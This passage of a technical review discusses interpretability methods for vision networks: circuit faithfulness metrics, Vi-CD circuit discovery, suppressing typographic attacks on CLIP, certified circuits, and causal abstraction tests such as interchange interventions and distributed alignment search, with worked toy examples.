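The evidence for the third claim is the weakest, and Olah and colleagues call it anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high–low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet. High–low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet.

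This evidence also concerns features rather than circuits. Olah and colleagues say that showing that circuits recur would require finding matching features in several layers of several networks, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. They planned a separate paper comparing curve detectors across models.

Curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* reports this response in many networks, including some trained on scenes. It may be better evidence than curve detection itself that networks build their detectors in similar ways, because almost any vision system might need to detect curves but has no obvious need to detect these lines. The response may instead come from the photographs, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. The paper offers both kinds of explanation and does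 not choose between them.

Some networks trained to play Atari games are an apparent exception, as Olah noted that they seemed largely to lack features with a clear meaning. This would fit a suggestion from the online discussion that networks contain recognisable structure because the world they learn from contains it. An Atari screen has much less of that structure than a photograph. If the suggestion is right, the third claim may hold for networks trained on natural images but not for others.

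Gorton's later work strengthens the case for understandable features, but she studied InceptionV1 again, so her results do not test universality. The method would have to change for vision transformers, because their attention heads have no fixed grids to read. A transformer could contain a wheel feature and a car feature and still combine them in a way that these diagrams cannot show.

Reading weights by hand is also too slow for much larger networks, and Olah listed scale among the open problems. Researchers have since written programs that search for circuits automatically, mostly in language models. These programs remove connections and keep those that matter for the output, so they can find a circuit even if no one understands its parts.

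## What makes a circuit faithful to the network

If no one understands a circuit's parts, people cannot judge the circuit by whether it makes sense, so researchers measure whether it is faithful to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

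### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose that a small network detects buses from wheels (w), windows (g) and lettering (l), each with an activation between 0 and 1. It first combines wheels and windows into a vehicle unit, and then checks for lettering:

v = max(0, w + g − 1)

bus = max(0, v + l − 1).

Someone proposes that the network looks for lettered windows first and wheels second:

p = max(0, g + l − 1)

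bus = max(0, w + p − 1).

Both versions simplify to max(0, w + g + l − 2), so they agree on every possible image. The proposal has perfect behavioural faithfulness, but its middle step is wrong. For a car without lettering, v is 1 and p is 0.

An experimenter can reveal the difference by changing the middle unit directly. If a picture shows only lettering and the experimenter sets the unit to 1, the network outputs a bus score of 1, while the proposal predicts 0 because there are no wheels. Interchange interventions apply the same idea to whole high-level models.

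Both kinds of faithfulness differ from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The two accounts of the bus detector are plausible, but they would be just as plausible if the network recognised buses by their colour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how closely an explanation's predicted activations match the network's at each layer, over a given distribution of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, doubt that layers are the right steps to compare, since several layers are sometimes equivalent to a single layer and circuits can span layers. They propose instead to test whether the description of each part is enough to reconstruct what that part computes, to within a chosen error. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this test.

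### Scoring a circuit

Most experiments on circuits test behavioural faithfulness. The experimenter keeps the circuit, replaces the activations of everything else with neutral values, and measures how well the network still performs. The measure m could be accuracy, or the bus score minus the score of the next-best class. A common way to put the result on a fixed scale is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅)),

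where m(C) is the result with only the circuit intact, m(full) is the result for the whole network, and m(∅) is the result when the experimenter has replaced everything. *Completeness* applies the same formula to what remains of the network without the circuit. Despite the name, a low value is better, because it means that little of the behaviour survives outside the circuit.

Suppose the full network scores 10 on a bus, the circuit alone scores 9, the rest of the network scores 3, and the network with everything replaced scores 2. Faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.875, and completeness is (3 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.125.

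A circuit can do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other if the network has a backup route. Suppose the network can recognise a bus either from wheels and windows or from lettering, and each route alone gives the full score of 10. A circuit with only the first route has a faithfulness of 1, but the rest of the network also scores 1. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would wrongly conclude that lettering doesn't matter.

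Faithfulness can also exceed 1. The toy car unit from earlier, max(0, 0.9w + 0.7g − 0.8s − 0.5), outputs 0.3 for an image with wheels, windows and stripes. Setting the stripe input to zero raises the output to 1.1. With zero as the replacement value, m(∅) is 0, so a circuit without the stripe input has a faithfulness of 1.1/0.3, or about 3.7. This circuit gives a stronger car signal but describes the unit poorly, because it omits the suppression by stripes.

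### What replaces the missing parts

The score depends on the values that replace the missing activations. For example, suppose a photograph of a car in front of a house has w = 1, g = 1 and s = 0, so the car unit gives 1.1. The proposed circuit contains only the wheel input. Over many images, the average activations are 0.5 for wheels, 0.5 for windows and 0.25 for stripes. Without the car, the windows of the house would still give g = 0.8.

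| Replacement values | Circuit alone | Everything replaced | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| average over many images | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| same photograph without the car | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

So the same circuit looks poor or quite good depending on the replacement. Replacing with zero can put later layers in a state that no photograph would produce. Averages usually stay closer to the normal range, although a combination of them may not match any real image either. The edited photograph, known as a corrupted input, tests only which parts carry the difference between the scenes with and without the car. The house supplies most of the window signal in both versions, so the window input looks almost unnecessary.

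Researchers have not agreed on a standard for faithfulness. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, includes thirteen algorithms for finding circuits and six diagnostics for evaluating them. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure and replacement values produced it.

Corrupted inputs are easier to make for text than for images. An experimenter studying how a language model identifies who received a drink can swap one name for another and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. An image has no equivalent of a single word to swap. A bus can span dozens of a vision transformer's patches, and covering it with a grey rectangle would create an unusual image and might leave the bus's outline visible.

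### Searching for edges in a vision transformer

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses image editing to get around this problem. Its method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which was developed for language models. ACDC treats the network as a graph of components and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026).

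In Vi-CD, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge represents what one component contributes to the input of a later one through the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, an experimenter can change what one component receives from another without changing what the others receive. All the heads in an attention block share one input node to keep the search manageable. With this grouping, a ViT-Base with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks has roughly 2,000 edges.

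The search for a class circuit works as follows.

1. Take 128 photographs of one class that the network classifies correctly. Pair each with a version in which one program has cut out the object and another has filled the gap with plausible background, a step called inpainting.
2. Run both versions through the network and record what each component adds to the residual stream.
3. Replace the value on one edge with its value from the inpainted version, and measure the change in the score for the class. If the change is below a threshold, drop the edge from the circuit. Repeat for the other edges.
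4. Run the network with the original values on the circuit's edges and the inpainted values on all the others. Measure how many of the photographs it still classifies correctly.

The search uses the class score and the final test uses accuracy, so the circuit isn't judged on exactly the quantity used to select it. Żukowska and colleagues tuned the threshold for each class to get a small circuit that kept over 80% of the performance.

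On a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD found circuits that used fewer than 10% of the edges and had near-perfect accuracy on their class. The strongest competing method, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance instead of testing it, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD is slower because it has to test every edge at least once.

These sparse circuits may not be simple. About 200 edges are enough to involve all 156 heads and MLP blocks, and each MLP block contains 4.7 million weights. A circuit with a tenth of the edges could therefore still use nearly all the network's weights.

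The inpainted images have the same background as the originals, so the circuit excludes connections that carry only background information, as Żukowska and colleagues intend. But the background still reaches the network through the replaced edges. If the network recognises buses partly by the road, the circuit can have near-perfect accuracy without containing anything about roads.

The accuracy test is also one-sided, because it uses only photographs of the circuit's own class. A corgi circuit that made the network output "corgi" for every image would get a perfect score. But in another experiment, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell the classes apart without further training. This suggests that the circuits carry information specific to their classes.

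### How much the circuits vary

Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different sample of photographs each time. They compared the circuits by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits for the same class typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If each has 200 edges, they share 150 at a similarity of 0.6 and about 178 at 0.8. Two random selections of a tenth of the network's edges would score about 0.05.

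Much of this overlap comes from a stable core, the 34.5% of edges (presumably of those selected in at least one run) that appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. Edges from attention heads varied the most. Circuits for related classes, such as corgis and other dogs or revolvers and rifles, also overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the network, where several overlapping circuits can do the same job, and suggest treating the result as a distribution of plausible circuits. That may be right, but part of the variation comes from the search. They note that an early choice between two similar edges can affect later ones, and the circuits became more consistent as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128. If the network is redundant, a circuit could also be faithful without being complete,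 like the bus circuit that left out the lettering.

### Removing the effect of misleading text

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written labels, and text in the image can cause errors, such as labeling a cat as a goose when "Goose" is written across the picture. Żukowska and colleagues looked for the circuits behind such errors in OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, using 13 misleading words. They reversed the roles of the images, treating the picture with text as the original and the one without it as the corrupted version, so the search kept the edges that carry the text's effect.

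They then tried to weaken this effect without deleting the circuit. For each component, they computed the average difference v between its normalised activations with and without text. When a new activation h pointed partly along v, they subtracted a multiple of that part:

h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v)/‖v‖².

The constant α sets the strength of the intervention. The attack success rate below is the share of images that the network labels with the misleading word.

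| Type of text | Attack success | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| one large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose α to reduce attack success by 90%, so the drop in attack success is weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy on images without text. That loss is only 1.2 percentage points for attacks that use one large word, but 7.2 points for attacks that place words around the border.

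The comparison with other edges is also important because a strong enough intervention almost anywhere might stop the network from reading text just by damaging the network. When Żukowska and colleagues applied the same procedure to equally many edges outside the circuit, attack success fell only after the network's accuracy had dropped sharply. The circuit therefore seems to contain connections that matter specifically for this mistake.

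A second experiment gave a less clear result. It used circuits for three kinds of gun to stop OpenCLIP from matching harmless images with captions that contained danger-related words. The rate of these mismatches fell from 11.7% to about 5%, but using random edges instead also lowered it, to about 9%. Roughly 40% of the improvement was therefore not specific to the circuits.

Other researchers have traced the effect of text in images to particular attention heads. *Dyslexify* (2025) zeroes the contributions of selected heads to the class token. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also separates heads that carry written words from heads that carry the meaning of the image, and reports accuracy gains of up to 46.9% under attack and a loss of less than 1% on ordinary images.

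The studies' findings appear to conflict on where in the network this happens. In *Dyslexify*, information about the text appears abruptly in the second half of the layers, while Żukowska and colleagues reduced the attacks by intervening in early layers. Both findings could be true if the patches carry the text first and later heads copy it to the class token, which is the part of the stream that *Dyslexify* changes.

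### A faithful circuit with unnamed parts

Suppose the circuit for "bus" includes an edge from the seventh head of layer 4 to the MLP block of layer 9. A reader learns from this that information passes along the edge and that the bus score depends on it, but not whether the information concerns wheels, a yellow surface or the position of the road. The name "bus circuit" comes from the photographs the experimenters chose, and none of the circuit's nodes has a meaning of its own.

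A Vi-CD circuit can therefore be faithful in its outputs and still explain little, because it identifies real connections without describing what they compute. It would fail the test that Gauderis and colleagues propose, because no one could reconstruct an MLP block's function from its place in the graph. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking next for the individual units within each edge that carry the most interpretable information. Other methods build circuits whose nodes are concepts from the start.

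### Circuits of individual units

Before Vi-CD, most methods for vision networks selected units or channels rather than edges. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few example images of a concept and traces how unit activations in different layers depend on one another. In a poster on the method, Rajaram describes a score that combines a unit's activation with the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the unit affects a later one. Dreyer and colleagues used the same two quantities to split polysemantic units.

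Rajaram's poster describes intervening on such a circuit by corrupting the connections between its first and second layers or by removing all its units. Removing the units protected CLIP from misleading text. Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, which is closer to completeness than to faithfulness. A circuit could pass this test because it contains one essential unit, even if it lacks most of the others it would need to produce the behaviour by itself.

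Individual units are easier to label than whole attention heads, but a circuit of units has to include or exclude each unit as a whole, even a polysemantic one that helps to detect both cats and cars. A circuit of edges can keep that unit's connection to the cat score and drop its connection to the car score.

A graph can also look like a circuit without having passed either kind of test. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) first finds a small part of an image that preserves the network's decision, then draws a graph of the most active channels. It scores each connection by multiplying the size of its weights by the earlier channel's activation strength. The score ignores the sign of the weights, so the stripe input of the toy car unit would get 0.8, almost as much as the wheel input's 0.9. *EXP-CAM* also uses gradients to find important channels, but neither the connection score nor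 the gradients measure what happens when the network runs on the selected channels alone.

### Circuits that survive changes to the data

If replacing a few photographs changes the circuit, the circuit may reflect those photographs more than the network. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a method that guarantees some stability, and they tested it on vision networks.

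1. Take 50 images of a class and make 1,000 random subsets, deleting each image with a probability of 0.6.
2. Run an existing method on each subset to select the most important channels in every layer.
3. Include a channel if there is strong statistical evidence that more than 95% of all such subsets would select it. Exclude it if more than 95% would reject it. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the circuit.

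The guarantee covers log(1.5 − τ)/log(p) edits, rounded down, where τ is the required share of subsets and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit: with 99.9% confidence, adding, deleting or replacing one image would not change the decision about any channel that the method had clearly included or excluded. Guarantees for more edits require more images. With 1,000 images per class, circuits certified for 59 edits were still more accurate than ordinary ones.

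Anani and colleagues tested the circuits by setting all other channels to zero. For ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, the best accuracies were:

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

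On ImageNet, the certified circuits used 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. The method also gave nearly the same circuits with different random seeds. Accuracy improved much less for a vision transformer, by at most about two percentage points.

The certified circuits are too accurate to be behaving like the network. On ImageNet-A, the network is right 7% of the time and the circuits are right 94% of the time, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. If the accuracy with every channel set to zero is close to 0%, the formula for faithfulness gives a score of about 13. Anani and colleagues call their measure sufficiency. It shows that the selected channels are enough to output the correct class, but not that the full network reaches its own outputs in the same way.

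As with Vi-CD, each circuit is tested only on images assigned to its own class, so some of the gain may come from a bias towards that class. The results on ImageNet-O make this more likely, because none of those images shows an object from ImageNet's list, so a high score can't mean the circuit recognised one correctly. The ImageNet scores also come from the same images that Anani and colleagues used to find the circuits.

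For the class "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels the method left out respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard the hand and wrist channels as spurious. But the full network may well use wrists to recognise watches, in which case a faithful circuit has to include the channels that respond to them. Comparing the circuit's mistakes with the network's, on images with and without watches, would test faithfulness more directly than measuring accuracy on watches.

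## Causal abstraction as a test of a high-level description

A circuit search starts from the network's own parts, whether or not anyone can name them. Causal abstraction starts from the other end. Someone writes down a small model in human terms, such as "wheels and windows make a vehicle, and a vehicle with lettering is a bus", and then tests whether the network responds as the model does when an experimenter interferes with its internal steps. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, divide the work into three stages:

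1. Propose a high-level model that might explain the network's behaviour.
2. Search for parts of the network that could correspond to the model's variables.
3. Swap the values of those parts between inputs, do the same in the model, and check whether the outputs agree.

### Two causal models and a translation

To compare the network with the proposal, both must be *structural causal models*. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values, a list of parents (the variables it directly depends on), and an equation that computes its value from theirs. A neural network already fits this definition, with pixels, units and scores as its variables and the weighted sums and cut-offs as its equations.

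An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a constant. In an *interchange intervention*, that constant is the value the variable takes on another input. The experimenter runs the model on a *source* input, records the variable's value, and then runs the model on a *base* input while holding the variable at that value.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first adds x and y and then adds z. The test uses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base's intermediate sum, 3, with the source's, 9, makes the proposed model output 9 + 3 = 12. If some location in the network holds the intermediate sum, copying its activations from the source run into the base run should also make the network output 12. This tests whether the network uses the sum, as well as whether the sum can be decoded, because the swap would have no effect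 if the rest of the network ignored those activations.

A single swap can fail to distinguish between two high-level models. A rival model that adds y and z first also predicts 12 for this pair of inputs, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the original model would still predict 12, but the rival would predict 15.

The proposal also needs an *alignment*, which assigns each high-level variable a group of network parts and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. In the basic version, the groups can't overlap, and any parts left over have no counterpart in the high-level model.

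Given an alignment, a high-level model H is a *constructive abstraction* of a network L if

τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention that the alignment can translate. Here τ is the translation, I is a group of parts and i is the value the experimenter gives it. On the left, the experimenter intervenes in the network and translates the result. On the right, they translate the input and the intervention, and then intervene in the high-level model. Both routes have to end in the same place. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, credit the explicit definition to Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and others around 2019, and trace the idea back at least to the 1990s.

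A description that meets the definition is true but may not be informative. For example, a causal model that maps images directly to classes, with no intermediate variables, passes whenever it gives the same outputs as the network.

### A network that computes "and"

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two units:

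H₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

H₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.

The network's answer is "true" if the output is above 0.

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | false |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | false |
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are right. The obvious high-level model has one variable for whether the first input is true, another for whether the second is true, and an output that is true if both are. The alignment pairs the first variable with H₁ and the second with H₂.

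There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, and for each pair an experimenter can swap either unit, which makes 32 interventions. In these six, the high-level model gives "true" and the network gives "false":

| Unit taken from the source | Base | Source | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | (F, T) | (T, T) | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| H₁ | (T, T) | (T, F) | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 |
| H₁ | (F, T) | (T, F) | 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 |
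| H₂ | (T, T) | (F, T) | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| H₂ | (T, F) | (T, T) | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 |
| H₂ | (T, F) | (F, T) | 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 |

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions on which the two models agree, here 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. They disagree on the other six because each unit also carries a little information about the other input. On (T, T), this extra information adds 0.05 per unit and raises the output from −0.05 to 0.05, but a swap can remove one or both of these contributions.

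The high-level model implies that H₁ stands for the first input alone, so it shouldn't matter where the value of H₁ came from. The swap tests this claim, so the failures matter even though some of these states never occur without a swap. H₁ is 0.45 only when the second input is false, and H₂ is 0.5 only when the first is false, so no input produces both. Whether such a small leak is important depends on how the description will be used.

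Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a failed intervention. (The size of the changes shows that it was one of the two with an output of −0.05.) The new network is

H₁ = 0.5012x₁ + 0.05x₂

H₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5512x₂

output = 1.0231H₁ + 1.0256H₂ − 0.9488.

The network agrees with the high-level model on all 32 interventions. The weakest case that should be true, with H₁ = 0.5012 and H₂ = 0.5512, now gives about 0.13, and the highest output that should be false is about −0.28. But both leaks of 0.05 remain. The network passes because its margins are wider and the test only checks which side of zero the output falls on. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a unit carries only its high-level variable.

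### Scores below 100 per cent

Trained networks rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. *Causal Abstraction* defines *approximate abstraction* by three choices: how to measure the disagreement between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the measurements into one number. To compute interchange intervention accuracy, researchers score each result as right or wrong, usually on randomly sampled pairs of inputs, and average the scores. Other definitions use the largest disagreement instead of the average.

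These choices matter. In the AND example, 24 of the 32 interventions should give "false", so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. The original network scores 81.25%, but it gets only two of the eight that should give "true" right. In both of those, the base and the source are (T, T), so the swap changes nothing. It fails the other six, including every case where the swap should change the answer from "false" to "true".

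An average can also hide that a causal model fits some inputs well and others badly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes using different causal models for different inputs. It tested several causal models of how GPT-2 small, a language model, adds three numbers. The one whose intermediate variable depends on all three numbers matched the network perfectly at every layer. Those with partial sums would reveal more about how the network adds, but they matched it less well.

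### Digits that point to other digits

Geiger and colleagues also ran the test on a vision network. Each image shows four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the right answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The high-level model has one variable for each digit, with the values 0 to 9, and an output that follows the pointer. It looks up each digit's label and doesn't model how to recognise a digit from pixels.

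The network was a ResNet18. The researchers divided the activation maps of an early layer into quadrants and aligned each one with the digit in the same quadrant of the image. During training, they held back some combinations of digit and position. For instance, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test then put digits in positions where the network had never seen them.

One experiment compared ordinary training with *interchange intervention training*, which swaps quadrants between images and adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the high-level model's. If the error reaches zero for every possible swap, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

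| Training | Correct answers, training | Correct answers, shifted test | Matching interventions, training | Matching interventions, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| with swapped quadrants | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| same, but swaps only within one position | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| with digits pasted into new images | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |

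The 88.80% in the first row is the only evidence here that an ordinary network contains the proposed structure. Geiger and colleagues attribute it to convolution, which keeps information from different parts of the image apart. That is plausible, and it suggests a modest reading of the result. The aligned layer comes right after the network's first filters and a pooling step, too early for the network to have recognised a digit. A quadrant there holds something close to a filtered picture, so swapping quadrants is a lot like pasting one digit over another. The result shows that the ordinary network mostly keeps the digits separate and follows the pointer, but it doesn't locate a step where the network has identified a digit as a 7. Such a step would have to be in a later layer, and Geiger and colleagues found that aligning later layers was ineffective.

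The 20.60% is also less informative than it looks, because the ordinary network got every shifted test image wrong, while the high-level model always follows the rule. If the base and the source are the same image, interchange intervention accuracy is ordinary accuracy, so a network that makes mistakes has to score badly against a model that makes none. A faithful description of this network on these images would have to reproduce its mistakes.

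The third row helps explain why interchange training worked. In the successful version, the researchers could move a quadrant to another position, such as a 2 from the top left to the top right. This gave the network an internal version of the combinations missing from its training images, along with the right answers. Without these moves, it failed the shifted test almost completely. Pasting digits into new images supplied similar combinations and produced most of the same improvement.

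So the 94.85% is for a network that the researchers had trained to match the description. They installed the abstraction rather than recovering it from an ordinary vision network. Installing one may still be useful, since it can give people a network they can describe accurately. But it is no evidence that the same description fits networks trained in the usual way.

An abstraction that a network has been trained to implement may still be an incomplete description of it. *InterpBench* (2024), which builds networks with known structure to test interpretability methods, points out that parts of the network outside the alignment can still affect the output after interchange training, even when the aligned parts behave correctly. It adds a term to the training loss to prevent this.

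*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses a simplified version of the task in which the digits also have colours. Networks could use either a digit's shape or its colour, and their accuracy on new images of the usual kind didn't show which they used. The experimenters therefore replaced digits, recoloured them and overwrote internal values. The intended high-level model uses only shape. For one group of networks, it mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

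### Learning which directions to swap

All these alignments pair a variable with a set of units. If the network stores its variables along other directions, the test will fail even when the high-level model is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a second AND network, whose two units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

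H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8.

This network also gives the right answer on all four inputs. When we replace H₁ in the base input (F, T) with its value from the source input (T, T), the high-level model gives "true", because the first variable now comes from the source. But the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false".

Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates Y₁ and Y₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. If the experimenter swaps Y₁ and rotates the result forward again, H₁ is 0.60 and H₂ is 1.28. The output is then 0.08, which is correctly "true". The description was right, and only the alignment was wrong.

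Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance. *Distributed alignment search* learns it as follows.

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply the layer's activations in both runs by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's coordinates, and leave the others as they are.
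4. Rotate back, and let the rest of the network finish the computation.
5. Compare the result with the high-level model's output after the same swap, and adjust R to reduce the difference. Repeat for many pairs of inputs.

For one variable, the new activation is

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh(base) + P₁Rh(source)),

where P₁ keeps the variable's coordinates and P₀ keeps the rest. The network's weights never change. In interchange intervention training the network moves towards the description, while here only the alignment moves, so distributed alignment search is a method for recovering abstractions. It also differs from a sparse autoencoder, which learns directions without any hypothesis about what they are for. The researcher still has to choose how many dimensions each variable gets, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this too.

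Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural high-level model compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. In the first layer, the method reached 100% accuracy. The best alignment from a search through groups of units reached 60%, and the unit-based alignment closest to the learned one reached 73%, where chance is about 50%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. In the later layers, accuracy fell towards chance, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

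A second experiment shows that a variable can pass the test even when the network represents something else. A language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". The search found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But the researchers could split the directions it found almost perfectly into one part for each word, so at that layer the network was storing "taxi" and "car" separately. The same check on the matching network found no such split, which is good evidence that it does represent "these two are the same".

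A wrong description of the bus detector could pass the test in the same way. Directions that seem to represent "vehicle" might represent wheels and windows separately, with later layers combining them. Swapping both together would have the same effect as swapping a single vehicle variable, so the outputs alone wouldn't show the difference.

Learning the alignment also gives the researcher more freedom to find a match. In a network with random weights, Geiger and colleagues could raise the accuracy when the layer was much larger than the input, but not when it was small. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) questions whether even perfect accuracy is enough when the alignment is flexible.

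### From digits to photographs

Digits suit this kind of test unusually well. The people who designed the pointer task wrote the rule that solves it, every digit has one of ten values, and every image is labelled, whereas none of this is true of recognising a bus in a photograph.

Someone must first propose the high-level model. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that in both causal abstraction and interchange training, the researcher supplies the causal model or the alignment and then tests or imposes it. In language research, linguistics offers ready-made candidates, but there is no accepted algorithm for telling a bus from a lorry. A failed test rules out only one proposal under one alignment, and guessing again is slow because even twenty candidate concepts make 190 pairs that an intermediate variable might combine. Methods that build concept graphs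 from the network upwards try to avoid this guessing.

The variables also need values. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between naming a variable, such as "brightness", and giving meaning to its states, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. Labels for units usually only name the variable. "Wheel" could mean that a wheel is present, how many there are, how much of one is visible, or where it is. Each choice gives a different causal model, and a swap can't be defined without choosing one.

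Present or absent is the simplest choice, but it can discard something that the network uses. An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows how easily this happens. A network computes the larger of two positive numbers with three units:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

output = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃).

Geiger and colleagues simplify the network in three steps, which are enough to build any alignment. They drop Y₃, merge Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, and reduce that variable's values to "the first number is at least as large" and "it is smaller". The high-level model then outputs whichever number the variable indicates. It is right for every input, and they present it as a constructive abstraction, but it fails an interchange intervention. With (3, 5) as the base and (9, 1) as the source, the high-level variable changes to "the first number is at least as large", so the model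 outputs 3. In the network, Y₁ becomes 8 and Y₂ becomes 0, while Y₃ is still 8, so the output is 8. The two outputs differ because Y₁ and Y₂ encode the size of the difference between the numbers as well as its direction, and the network's output depends on both.

A wheel variable with two values would probably have the same problem. Wheels from a lorry and from a toy car both count as "present", but swapping in one or the other could affect the bus score quite differently. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, observe that most definitions of abstraction fail in such cases, because one high-level intervention corresponds to several low-level ones with different effects. They propose a more general definition that allows this and report experiments with images. Their work mainly addresses low-level models that are unknown and have to be studied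 through limited data, which is the opposite of the case with a neural network.

Using pixels instead of concepts as variables avoids both difficulties, because no one has to guess the variables or argue about their values. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses a causal model with one variable for each pixel, which is either visible or masked, and an output for whether the class stays the same. However, the model doesn't include concepts such as wheels or describe any of the network's internal steps.

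No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a high-level model with variables such as wheels and windows on an ordinary photograph classifier. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) still calls mechanistic research on vision transformers an emerging field. Vi-CD uses activation patching, which replaces activations with their values from another input. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), activation patching does not necessarily assume a complete high-level causal model.

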